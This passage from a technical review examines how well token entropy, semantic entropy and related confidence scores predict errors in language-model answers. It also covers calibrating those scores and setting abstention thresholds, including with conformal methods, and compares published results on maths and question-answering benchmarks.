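Here u is the original score, n is the number of tokens, and α and β come from outputs that need no labels. This suits translation, where quality hardly depended on length. On GSM8K, longer solutions were more often wrong, so removing all influence of length would discard a useful clue. For such tasks, the researchers fit a second line for quality against length, which requires graded answers, and put that trend back into the score.

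Answer length can also distort the grades used to test a score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that grading errors bias AUROC whenever they are correlated with the uncertainty score. They compared eight scores under seven ways of grading answers. Length alone was a competitive warning signal when they graded by word overlap with a reference answer, which tends to penalise long answers, but it came last when another language model judged correctness. A sum of token scores that does well under word-overlap grading may therefore only be predicting which answers will be marked down for their length.

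### Repeated solutions to the same problem

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of combining token entropies on the same solutions. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, answer each of the 500 MATH500 problems twenty times, and kept the 9,951 solutions that were not empty. For each solution, they computed the mean entropy, the peak entropy, and the largest jump in entropy from one token to the next.

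| Score | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 (0.731–0.760) |
| Largest jump | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 (0.711–0.736) |
| Peak entropy | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 (0.660–0.694) |

The mean token score was the best warning of a wrong answer, and the peak score was the worst. Even correct solutions typically contained a token with entropy above 3 nats, so a single very uncertain token was weak evidence of an error. The intervals come from resampling whole problems.

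Ding and colleagues' AUROC of 0.746 is much better than the 0.571 that Zhang and colleagues found for mean single-pass entropy on the same problems with Llama-3.2-1B. The two studies used different models. Ding and colleagues also graded solutions by the boxed answer at the end, so a solution that rambled without giving one could count as wrong, and such text may well have high entropy.

A pooled AUROC also mixes the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones with the ability to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues show this with an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the first and one on the second. Every answer to the first question has a certainty of 1, and every answer to the second has a certainty of 0. Pooling all twenty answers gives an AUROC of 0.9, although the score only separates the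 easier question from the harder one and can't distinguish right from wrong answers to either.

Ding and colleagues partly address this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The model gave both on 463 problems, and on 88% of these the wrong solutions had a higher mean entropy. The median increase was 84%. But this compares the average over all the wrong solutions with the average over all the right ones, which removes much of the noise. For one right and one wrong solution picked at random, the wrong one would probably have the higher entropy less than 88% of the time.

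Zhou and colleagues tested models on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. For every model and every measure of certainty, the score was better at identifying easy questions than at identifying correct answers to the same question. For both Qwen3 models and one of the two Gemma 4 models, negative entropy was close to chance or below it at telling correct answers from wrong ones to the same question. Both abilities can help a user who sees one answer to each question, but someone choosing among several answers to one question needs the second and should test it on the model they are using.

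Ding and colleagues found that wrong solutions had the highest entropy on problems the model usually solved and the lowest on those it usually failed. They conclude that entropy identifies mistakes that another attempt may correct. This limits the use of entropy as a warning, because it rises least for the errors a model makes consistently.

Their own method uses entropy to choose where to restart an answer. It finds the entropy peak, goes back to the largest jump in the few tokens before it, moves from there to a natural break in the text and regenerates the rest. Adding one such revision to every ten made at random points raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.6% to 77.6%. As in the code decoder of He and colleagues, a false alarm only wastes computation.

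### The whole solution or only the answer

Ma and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of token choices, using Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and Qwen3-4B. The test problems were 1,319 from GSM8K, 400 from GSMHard and 300 from SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. They took the arithmetic and geometric means of token probabilities over either the whole solution or the final answer alone, and compared these with disagreement between dropout passes. The table shows the expected calibration error on two of the three sets.

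| Model and problems | Accuracy | Whole solution, arithmetic mean | Whole solution, geometric mean | Answer only, arithmetic mean | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.152 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 77.5% | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 25.8% | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.078 |
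| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 32.0% | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.188 |

The answer tokens gave the worst results because nearly all their probabilities were close to 1. For Qwen3-8B, the calibration error on every set equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if confidence were always 100%. The answer usually follows from the reasoning, even when the reasoning is unsound.

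Taking the arithmetic mean over the whole solution reduced the error for all fifteen combinations of model and problem set. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the researchers also tracked the running average of the token probabilities. This average started out similar for right and wrong solutions, then tended to rise in the right ones and fall in the wrong ones. They conclude that the useful signal accumulates from many small differences.

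That is plausible, but the low calibration errors are weaker evidence for it than they appear. When a score is too high throughout, its calibration error equals the average score minus the accuracy. Adding the calibration error to the accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B gives an average score of about 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.89 on the harder GSMHard, although accuracy fell from 77.5% to 25.8%. The score looked well calibrated on easy problems largely because typical token probabilities happen to be close to models' accuracy on them.

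The Brier score supports this reading. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it was 0.131 with the whole-solution average, while stating 82.4% for every answer would score 0.145. This gives a skill score of about 0.10, so the average discriminates only slightly between right and wrong solutions. The geometric mean does better on GSMHard because it can never exceed the arithmetic mean, so it reduces overconfidence whether or not the improbable tokens mark errors.

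Zhou and colleagues found that, for four of their five models, the final answer was the best part of the text for ranking solutions to one question. This seems to conflict with the results on answer tokens, but they measured ranking rather than calibration, and they replaced probabilities with the gap between the logits of the first and the twentieth most probable tokens. That gap keeps growing after the top probability has become indistinguishable from 1. They also found that the start of a solution indicates how hard the question is, while most evidence about whether the answer is correct appears near the end. They therefore used early certainty to decide how many solutions to generate and late certainty to weight the votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens used by a plain vote among 256 solutions, which reached 78.7%.

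### Dropout disagreement on a frozen answer

For the dropout score, Ma and colleagues computed the disagreement D at every token of the frozen final answer. They converted it into a confidence by taking 1 − D, clipping negative values to zero, and averaging over the answer tokens. This score had the lowest calibration error of any score for every model on GSMHard and for DeepSeek-R1-8B on GSM8K, so dropout can reveal instability that does not show in saturated probabilities.

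However, the researchers had tuned the dropout rate on labelled problems, which gave this score an advantage over the untuned single-pass scores. Once they fitted a correction to every score, the order on GSMHard reversed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the whole-solution average had a calibration error of 0.055, compared with 0.122 for dropout disagreement, and the average also had the lower error for the other four models. The confidence intervals overlap, but the extra passes brought no visible benefit.

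On GSMHard, dropout disagreement also had a worse Brier score for four of the five models than using the same confidence for every answer. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.252, compared with 0.228 for giving every answer a 35% chance of being right. The confidences were about right on average but did little to identify which answers were wrong.

Asking the model whether its answer is true, and reading off the probability of "True", is a second check that takes less computation. Ma and colleagues appended this question to the finished solution instead of starting a new prompt, which saved 88% of the token processing. The calibration error was no higher in ten of the fifteen cases.

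### Correcting the scores, and moving the correction elsewhere

Isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right, was generally the best correction. When fitted on the full calibration sets, it reduced the error of Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token score from 0.622 to 0.064 on GSMHard and from 0.166 to 0.056 on GSM8K. Fifty labelled problems were often enough for a large improvement. GSMHard, the harder set, needed fewer than GSM8K because a random sample of fifty problems contains about 32 wrong answers, compared with about 9 on GSM8K.

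Such a correction cannot make a score better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of the answer-token score from 0.298 to 0.077, but the Brier score afterwards was 0.217. Giving every answer the same 70.1% probability of being correct, which was the model's accuracy, would have produced a slightly better Brier score of 0.210.

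Corrections also transferred unevenly. For Llama-3.1-8B, a correction fitted on GSMHard raised the error on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.355, because it lowered scores that are usually justified on easier problems. One fitted on GSM8K reduced the error on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.413, which is still useless. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, corrections for GSMHard helped whichever model they were fitted on. On GSM8K, a correction fitted on Llama made almost no difference to Qwen, but one fitted on Qwen raised Llama's error to 0.624. With Platt scaling, the error rose to 0.824, which is Llama's accuracy, so the corrected confidence must have been close to zero for nearly every answer. Qwen's scores are so close to 1 that an ordinary Llama score is probably very low by comparison.

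### Following attention back from the answer

A confidence score can use the final answer and the earlier tokens it depends on, instead of the whole solution or the answer alone. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) starts at the answer and uses the model's attention weights to find the earlier tokens that influenced it most, then the tokens that influenced those, and so on back through the reasoning. In the simplest version, confidence is the product of the probabilities of the answer and the selected tokens. The full version keeps at most ten selected tokens and adds up the probability of the answer over likely alternatives to them.

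They tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, on the harder MATH problems and on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. The table gives averages over the models.

| Score | GSM8K: AUROC / calibration error | MATH: AUROC / calibration error | BBH: AUROC / calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.618 / 0.332 | 0.693 / 0.353 | 0.594 / 0.335 |
| Summed token entropy | 0.671 / – | 0.786 / – | 0.636 / – |
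| Product of all token probabilities | 0.667 / 0.500 | 0.790 / 0.500 | 0.636 / 0.453 |
| Attention chain, full version | 0.613 / 0.336 | 0.695 / 0.258 | 0.667 / 0.242 |

Token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well. Summed entropy did better than mean entropy because wrong solutions to the mathematics problems were longer. Length also inflated summed scores in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. When right and wrong solutions had similar lengths, as with DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, the sum's advantage shrank. The attention chain ranked answers no better than mean entropy on the mathematics problems and somewhat better on BBH.

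The large calibration errors need careful interpretation because the researchers used 1 minus the mean entropy as the confidence, which puts it on an arbitrary scale, and discarded answers until half of those remaining were right. An average confidence of 0.83 therefore gives an error of 0.33, but it would be about right for a model that solves 83% of the problems. The product of all token probabilities has an error of 0.5 because multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives almost zero, while half the answers were correct.

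The attention chain's better calibration may also depend little on the probabilities it selects. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, kept the selected tokens but replaced all their probabilities with one constant for each model and problem set, and calibration generally improved. With a constant, the product depends only on the number of tokens in the chain, so that number may explain the better calibration.

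This led them to count instead the positions where two models strongly disagree about the next token. A second model rescores the solution, and a position counts if the disagreement between the two predictions exceeds a threshold. Confidence is 0.95 with no such positions, falls linearly to 0.05 at ten, and stays there for higher counts. Across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems, the average calibration error was 0.130, compared with 0.327 for a score based on token entropy and 0.308 for the attention chain. The method also works on a closed model's solution, by comparing two open models from the same family.

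Accuracy fell almost steadily as the count rose, which is more encouraging than most results for disagreement between noisy copies of one model. But longer solutions have more positions to count and are also wrong more often. Li, Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold for each model family using labelled problems. The natural way to judge whether the second model is worth running would be to compare this method with a count of high-entropy tokens tuned in the same way.

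### Grouping answers by meaning

Uncertainty about wording raises token entropy at the start of an answer, and no choice of tokens removes that uncertainty. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30%, "The capital is Paris" 20% and "Lyon" 10%. The entropy over these four texts is 1.28 nats. It would be the same if the model named four different cities with those probabilities.

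Semantic entropy ignores the phrasing. A user draws several answers from the model, groups those with the same meaning, usually with the help of a second model, and computes the entropy over the groups:

H_sem = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of all the texts with meaning c. In the example, Paris has 0.9 and Lyon 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. With four different cities it would remain 1.28. Li, Qiang and colleagues trace the method to a 2023 paper by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar.

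P(c) can come from the probabilities of the sampled texts or from how often each meaning occurs. The first option brings back the length effect, as Santilli and colleagues point out, because a longer phrasing usually has a lower probability. Counting avoids this, but with ten samples it can only give probabilities in steps of 10%.

Grouping answers by meaning does not solve every problem. London, Leeds and Cardiff are all correct answers to a request for a British city, but they differ in meaning, so semantic entropy stays high. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. Short answers can also vary too little for semantic entropy to be informative. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, found that sampled answers to multiple-choice questions fell into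 only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for free-form answers. Token scores did better than sampling on short answers but lost that advantage on long ones, where correctness depends less on any single token. Sampling also required 6 to 11 times as much computation. For models with 26 to 72 billion parameters, asking the model whether its answer was true worked better than every sampling method.

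### Calibration at the level of meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues use the share of sampled answers in the largest group instead of entropy, and call it semantic confidence. If 35 of 50 sampled answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions with that confidence. Unlike mean token entropy, semantic confidence is already a probability, so it needs no conversion when the model is calibrated.

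Training a model to predict tokens can also calibrate its confidence in meanings. The researchers explain this by extending the argument for token calibration. Suppose a model's semantic confidence is 70% on a set of questions, but only 60% of its most common answers are right. Making every phrasing of those answers slightly less probable would lower the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. But the adjustment has to start with the first token, so the model must be able to predict its answer before writing anything. That is easy for a question about a capital city and hard for a problem that takes ten steps of calculation.

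The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for models that have had reinforcement learning or that reason before answering. The researchers tested this in over 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, on two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers per question, with the model giving a single word or phrase, a sentence, or written reasoning followed by an answer.

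Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Model size made little difference, and even some models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model can be wrong much more often than a large one and still be well calibrated if its semantic confidence is correspondingly lower.

Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. To find out which training step caused this, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a third that was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the responses people prefer. This differs from *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, which attributed most of the loss of calibration to instruction tuning. Three versions of one model are too few to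 establish the cause, but the result fits the theory, because preference training, unlike fine-tuning on examples, does not reward accurate token probabilities.

Written reasoning damaged calibration on mathematics. Base models became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, if 20 of 50 solutions agree on the right answer and the other 30 give various wrong answers, the confidence is only 40%. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, which consists mainly of competition-level problems. Underconfident scores mostly cause false alarms, while overconfident scores let errors through, so the same model may need a different warning threshold for each dataset.

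The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism. They trained small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Semantic calibration was good when the adapter predicted this distribution well and poor when it did not, which tended to happen when the model wrote out its reasoning. The test does not require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it before labelling any data to predict whether semantic confidence will be reliable.

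The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned what people usually write may give the same false answer to such a question in all 50 samples.

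## Turning the score into an error rate and a rule for abstaining

A user needs past answers labelled as right or wrong to work out how likely an answer with an entropy of 2 nats is to be wrong, and whether to rely on it.

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 answers, sorts them by entropy and divides them into five equal groups. The error rates, from the lowest-entropy group to the highest, are 4%, 8%, 14%, 26% and 48%, for a total of 200 errors. Entropy then has an AUROC of 0.765, similar to its results in several of the tests on real models.

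### Mapping a score to an error probability

The five groups already form a simple mapping, like Xiao and Wang's table of caption verbs. This method, called binning, assumes that the error rate is about the same throughout each group. That is doubtful in the last group, where entropy may range from moderate to extreme. Narrower groups make the assumption safer but contain fewer labels. With fifty groups of 20 answers, one error changes a group's rate by five percentage points.

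Platt scaling uses a smooth curve instead:

P(error | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

where s is the score and a and b are the values that make the observed labels most probable. The method assumes that the log-odds of an error, ln(P / (1 − P)), rise in a straight line with the score. In the example the log-odds are −3.18, −2.44, −1.82, −1.05 and −0.08. If entropy rises by equal steps from group to group, a straight line through these values predicts error rates of 3.8%, 7.8%, 15.3%, 27.8% and 45.2%, which is close. With only two parameters, Platt scaling needs few labels, but it fits badly if the error rate stays flat up to some entropy and then jumps.

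Isotonic regression maps scores to error rates so that the error rate never falls as the score rises. Of all such mappings, it selects the one with the smallest total squared distance from the labels, counting an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. It merges neighbouring scores when the lower score has the higher error rate. In the table of caption verbs, for example, the second group had an error rate of 2.9% and the third only 1.9%, so isotonic regression would give both their combined rate of about 2.3%.

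This flexibility makes the estimates unreliable at the ends of the range. If the true error rate of the most confident answers is 4%, there is a 44% chance that the twenty lowest-entropy answers in the labelled set are all right. If they are, isotonic regression predicts an error rate of exactly zero for such answers. Ma and colleagues often got large improvements from fifty labels, but fifty labels provide almost no information about rare errors at low entropy.

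All these mappings can repair calibration, because they replace an arbitrary number with an observed frequency. A mapping that always rises with the score cannot improve the ranking, because it keeps the answers in the same order, so a developer would still accept the same 200 of the 1,000 answers first. Isotonic regression can also create ties, which count as half. Better ranking requires new information, such as a second signal.

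### Changing the temperature of the token distribution

Temperature scaling adjusts the token probabilities before entropy is computed from them. The developer chooses the temperature τ that gives the lowest average negative log-probability on the tokens of known correct answers. This assumes that the model ranks the candidate tokens well and that one factor can correct its confidence everywhere.

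Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the tokens at any single position, but it can change the order of the entropies across positions. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats at every temperature. A distribution with 0.9 on one token and the rest spread evenly over forty others also has 0.69 nats at τ = 1, but 0.004 at τ = 0.5 and 3.13 at τ = 2. A new temperature can therefore raise or lower AUROC, while applying a strictly increasing function to the finished score can't.

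Lamb and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted to tokens also calibrates confidence in the meaning of an answer. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. The models answered TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory, and SQuAD questions from a passage containing the answer. The researchers fitted the temperature τ on about 60,000 questions per dataset and tested it on 2,000 others. One of their measures was the semantic confidence used by Nakkiran and colleagues, which they computed from ten sampled answers.

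They compared the fitted temperature with two fixed values common in earlier work, 0.5 and 1.0, and with more flexible methods, including a small extra network that chooses a separate temperature for each position. The table gives calibration errors for the share of answers in the largest group.

| Model and questions | Fitted τ | Better fixed temperature | Fitted temperature | Separate temperature per position |
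|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 1.26 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 2.00 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.149 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 1.38 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 1.80 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.204 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 2.41 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.315 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 1.75 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 1.18 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.152 |
| Ministral, Natural Questions | 1.70 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.139 |
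| Ministral, SQuAD | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

The single fitted temperature helped most on Natural Questions, where the models were most overconfident. On SQuAD, it made calibration slightly worse for two models and clearly worse for Ministral, because the models answered about 95% of questions correctly and were already well calibrated. The paper lists the better fixed-temperature results on the first two datasets under 0.5. They probably came from a temperature of 1.0, because Ministral's fitted temperature on TriviaQA was exactly 1.00 for five confidence measures, and four of those had calibration errors within 0.001 of the values listed under 0.5.

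The extra network reached almost zero training loss but did worse on new questions. Lamb and colleagues suspect that it mainly fitted filler words and punctuation, which are much more common than the words that carry the answer. They also tried a form of Platt scaling with a separate multiplier and offset for every token in the vocabulary. This was little better than the fixed temperatures, and it can change which token is most probable.

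The fitted temperature also improved discrimination. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen's greedy answers, which stay the same at every temperature. For these answers, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.833 with the better fixed temperature to 0.849 with the fitted one on TriviaQA, from 0.749 to 0.758 on Natural Questions, and from 0.653 to 0.707 on SQuAD. These figures use the version of semantic entropy that counts answers; a version that weights answers by their probability got slightly worse on Natural Questions. All the results concern short answers, so they do not show whether a fitted temperature helps to find errors at single tokens.

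### Risk and coverage

A risk–coverage curve shows the consequences of every possible threshold for abstaining. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, the curve passes through these points:

| Coverage | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| 40% | 400 | 24 | 6% |
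| 60% | 600 | 52 | 8.7% |
| 80% | 800 | 104 | 13% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If the threshold has to fall between groups, the model can answer only one question in five at a target error rate of 5%, even though an AUROC of 0.765 seems fairly good.

Even that 20% is uncertain. With 8 errors among 200 answers, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%, so the error rate on new questions may exceed the target. If the observed rate stays at 4%, the developer needs about 1,000 accepted answers to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. At 20% coverage, that means labelling about 5,000 randomly sampled answers. Choosing the threshold also biases the estimated error rate downward, because the most generous threshold that meets the target on one sample is often one with few errors in that sample by chance.

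A perfect score would do far better. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit on abstention that holds for every method:

share of questions refused ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

where μ is the error rate when the model answers everything and α is the target. The limit assumes the best case, in which every refused answer would have been wrong. With μ = 20% and α = 5%, it is 15.8%. Refusing 158 wrong answers leaves 42 errors among 842 answers, which is 5%. Entropy requires the model to refuse 800 questions to meet the same target, and most of those refusals withhold correct answers.

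The excess area summarises this gap over all thresholds. It is the area under the risk–coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking, in which every wrong answer is refused before any right one. If the order within each group is random, the area in the example is 0.089. The area for a perfect ranking is 0.021, because errors are unavoidable once coverage passes 80%. The excess is 0.068, compared with 0.179 for a random ordering of all answers.

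Target calibration error measures whether the rule delivers the error rate its user asked for:

TCE = mean over α of |R_test(α) − α|

R_test(α) is the selective risk on new questions when the developer has tuned the threshold to target α on other data. If results on new questions match the example, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produce risks of 4%, 8.7% and 13%, and the average gap is 1.4 percentage points. The formula treats overly cautious and overly lax rules the same, so a developer who cares mainly about safety should also check whether each risk is above or below its target.

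### Confident errors set a floor

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the multiple-choice options). Another language model judged the answers. For each model and set, the researchers used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for tuning the threshold and 15% for testing.

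They tested three scores related to entropy. The simplest is mean token log-loss, the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens. The other two are semantic entropy over ten sampled answers and a linear probe that predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal values. For comparison, they trained a correctness probe on the internal values at the end of the prompt to predict whether the answer will be right. The probe can trigger a refusal before the model writes anything. They also combined the correctness probe with each entropy score by logistic regression.

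Many of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA had a semantic entropy at or near zero because its ten samples agreed almost completely, yet some of these answers were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with identical scores. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 48 of them are wrong. A threshold must accept all 400 or none, so the error rate cannot go below 12% unless the model refuses every question. The correctness probe gave different scores to Qwen's low-entropy answers and often predicted a higher risk for the wrong ones.

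When Ministral abstained on BioASQ using the entropy scores alone, its error rate never fell below 15% at any useful coverage. When the researchers tuned the threshold to a stricter target, the actual error rate stayed well above that target. Adding the correctness probe lowered the minimum error rate and brought the actual rates much closer to the targets.

The table gives the excess area followed by the target calibration error, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. Lower is better for both.

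| Model and questions | Accuracy | Mean token log-loss | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 64.2% | 0.194 / 0.181 | 0.045 / 0.041 | 0.055 / 0.049 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 52.3% | 0.259 / 0.267 | 0.094 / 0.045 | 0.046 / 0.077 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 55.6% | 0.323 / 0.280 | 0.170 / 0.215 | 0.138 / 0.057 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 71.5% | 0.091 / 0.031 | 0.066 / 0.036 | 0.073 / 0.029 |
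| Llama, BioASQ | 48.3% | 0.244 / 0.198 | 0.163 / 0.073 | 0.184 / 0.095 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 40.4% | 0.251 / 0.260 | 0.210 / 0.197 | 0.202 / 0.389 |
| Gemma, BioASQ | 36.4% | 0.274 / 0.465 | 0.152 / 0.094 | 0.148 / 0.079 |
| Ministral, BioASQ | 50.3% | 0.212 / 0.187 | 0.132 / 0.071 | 0.114 / 0.061 |
| Llama, MedicalQA | 22.0% | 0.225 / 0.437 | 0.210 / 0.332 | 0.236 / 0.414 |
| Qwen, MedicalQA | 23.3% | 0.280 / 0.536 | 0.248 / 0.598 | 0.243 / 0.374 |
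| Gemma, MedicalQA | 17.3% | 0.245 / 0.657 | 0.208 / 0.519 | 0.144 / 0.657 |
| Ministral, MedicalQA | 23.3% | 0.289 / 0.583 | 0.161 / 0.196 | 0.271 / 0.532 |

Mean token log-loss, the score closest to token entropy, was usually the worst basis for abstaining. For Llama on TriviaQA, its excess area was 0.194, compared with 0.045 for semantic entropy.

The probe helps less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. Adding it to log-loss reduced the excess area in nine of the twelve cases and the target calibration error in eight. Adding it to semantic entropy reduced the excess area in only seven cases and the calibration error in only five. For Llama on TriviaQA, semantic entropy did better without the probe, probably because it already ranked the answers so well that a weaker signal mostly added noise.

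On MedicalQA, neither the probe alone nor its combination with semantic entropy reliably improved target calibration. The models got 77% to 83% of these questions wrong. By Kotte's formula, even a perfect score would require refusing between 67% and 75% of them to reach a 30% error rate. Gemma's rule refused every question at all targets. Phillips and colleagues substitute the model's overall error rate in that case, so Gemma's value of 0.657 does not describe an actual error rate.

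These estimates are all rough because each test set had about 150 questions, so at 20% coverage a single mistake changes the error rate by more than three percentage points. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave short answers. Larger models may make different confident errors, and longer answers may mix true and false statements. But whatever the model's size, a stricter threshold cannot remove the error floor if enough wrong answers share the lowest scores with right ones.

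### Abstaining with several sets of weights

Weight samples could lower this floor if they disagreed about answers that one model gives confidently. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, tested abstention with such samples on German-to-English translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates a set of candidate translations and picks the one most similar to the rest. The average similarity of candidate y to the others is its expected utility:

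U(y) = (1/|H|) Σ_{y′ ∈ H} u(y, y′)

where H is the set of candidates and u measures the similarity of two texts. If the candidates have little in common, expected utility is low and the system can abstain.

The researchers drew candidates either from four samples of one learned weight distribution or from four separately trained models. When the models sampled their translations at random, expected utility worked well even with a single model, and several sets of weights improved it further. With beam search, the single-model score failed completely. Beam search tends to find near-copies of the same sentence, so the candidates can agree even when the translation is bad. Comparing whole translations from separately trained models worked much better.

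Averaging the models' next-token distributions was sometimes unreliable with beam search, though spreading the weight samples further apart helped. The results support using weight samples for abstention, but they provide little evidence about per-class variance, because the score compares complete texts. The researchers also measured the average quality of the accepted translations, so their curves cannot show how often an accepted translation was wrong.

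### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee for new answers, which ordinary tuning on past answers lacks. It assumes that the labelled questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent random draws from one pool of questions satisfy this. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all the scores. With 99 labelled scores, for example, the chance that a new score is no higher than the 90th smallest is at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the score predicts errors poorly, but it is then less useful.

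Xu and Lu (2025), in *TECP*, apply the method to token entropy. They sample ten answers to each question and score each answer by the sum of its token entropies. They use the scores of correct answers to labelled questions to set a threshold that should keep a share 1 − α of correct answers. For a new question, they return every sampled answer that scores below the threshold. They aim for this set to contain a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

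In tests with six models on TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage, 94% to 100% of the sets contained a right answer at α = 0.1. But for every model, the sets held about nine of the ten samples at α = 0.1, five at α = 0.5, and one at α = 0.9. A score unrelated to correctness would produce the same sizes. If entropy separated right answers from wrong ones, a threshold that keeps 90% of the right answers would remove many more than 10% of the wrong ones. The sizes could also mean that nearly all the samples were right, but that is unlikely for the smallest model, with a billion parameters.

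Xu and Lu also discarded every question that none of the ten samples answered correctly, so their guarantee does not cover questions the model can't answer, where a warning matters most. More generally, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a guarantee about a set of answers does not control the error rate among individually accepted answers. A set of nine answers may contain one right answer and eight wrong ones.

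Conformal risk control directly limits the chance of giving a wrong answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies it to mathematics problems. Given n labelled problems and a target α, the method rounds (n + 1)α down to a whole number j and sets the threshold at the j-th lowest score among the wrong answers. A new wrong answer gets through only if its score is among the j lowest of all the wrong answers, including itself. At most j of the n + 1 problems can meet this condition, and the new problem is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that its answer is wrong and gets through is at most j/(n + 1). With 300 problems and a target of 6.5%, j is 19 and the limit is 6.3%.

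This limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model refuses. In the five-group example, a 5% target allows up to 49 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, with coverage of about 58%. About 8% of the answers given would then be wrong, so "5% risk" would mislead a user who takes it to mean one in twenty of those answers.

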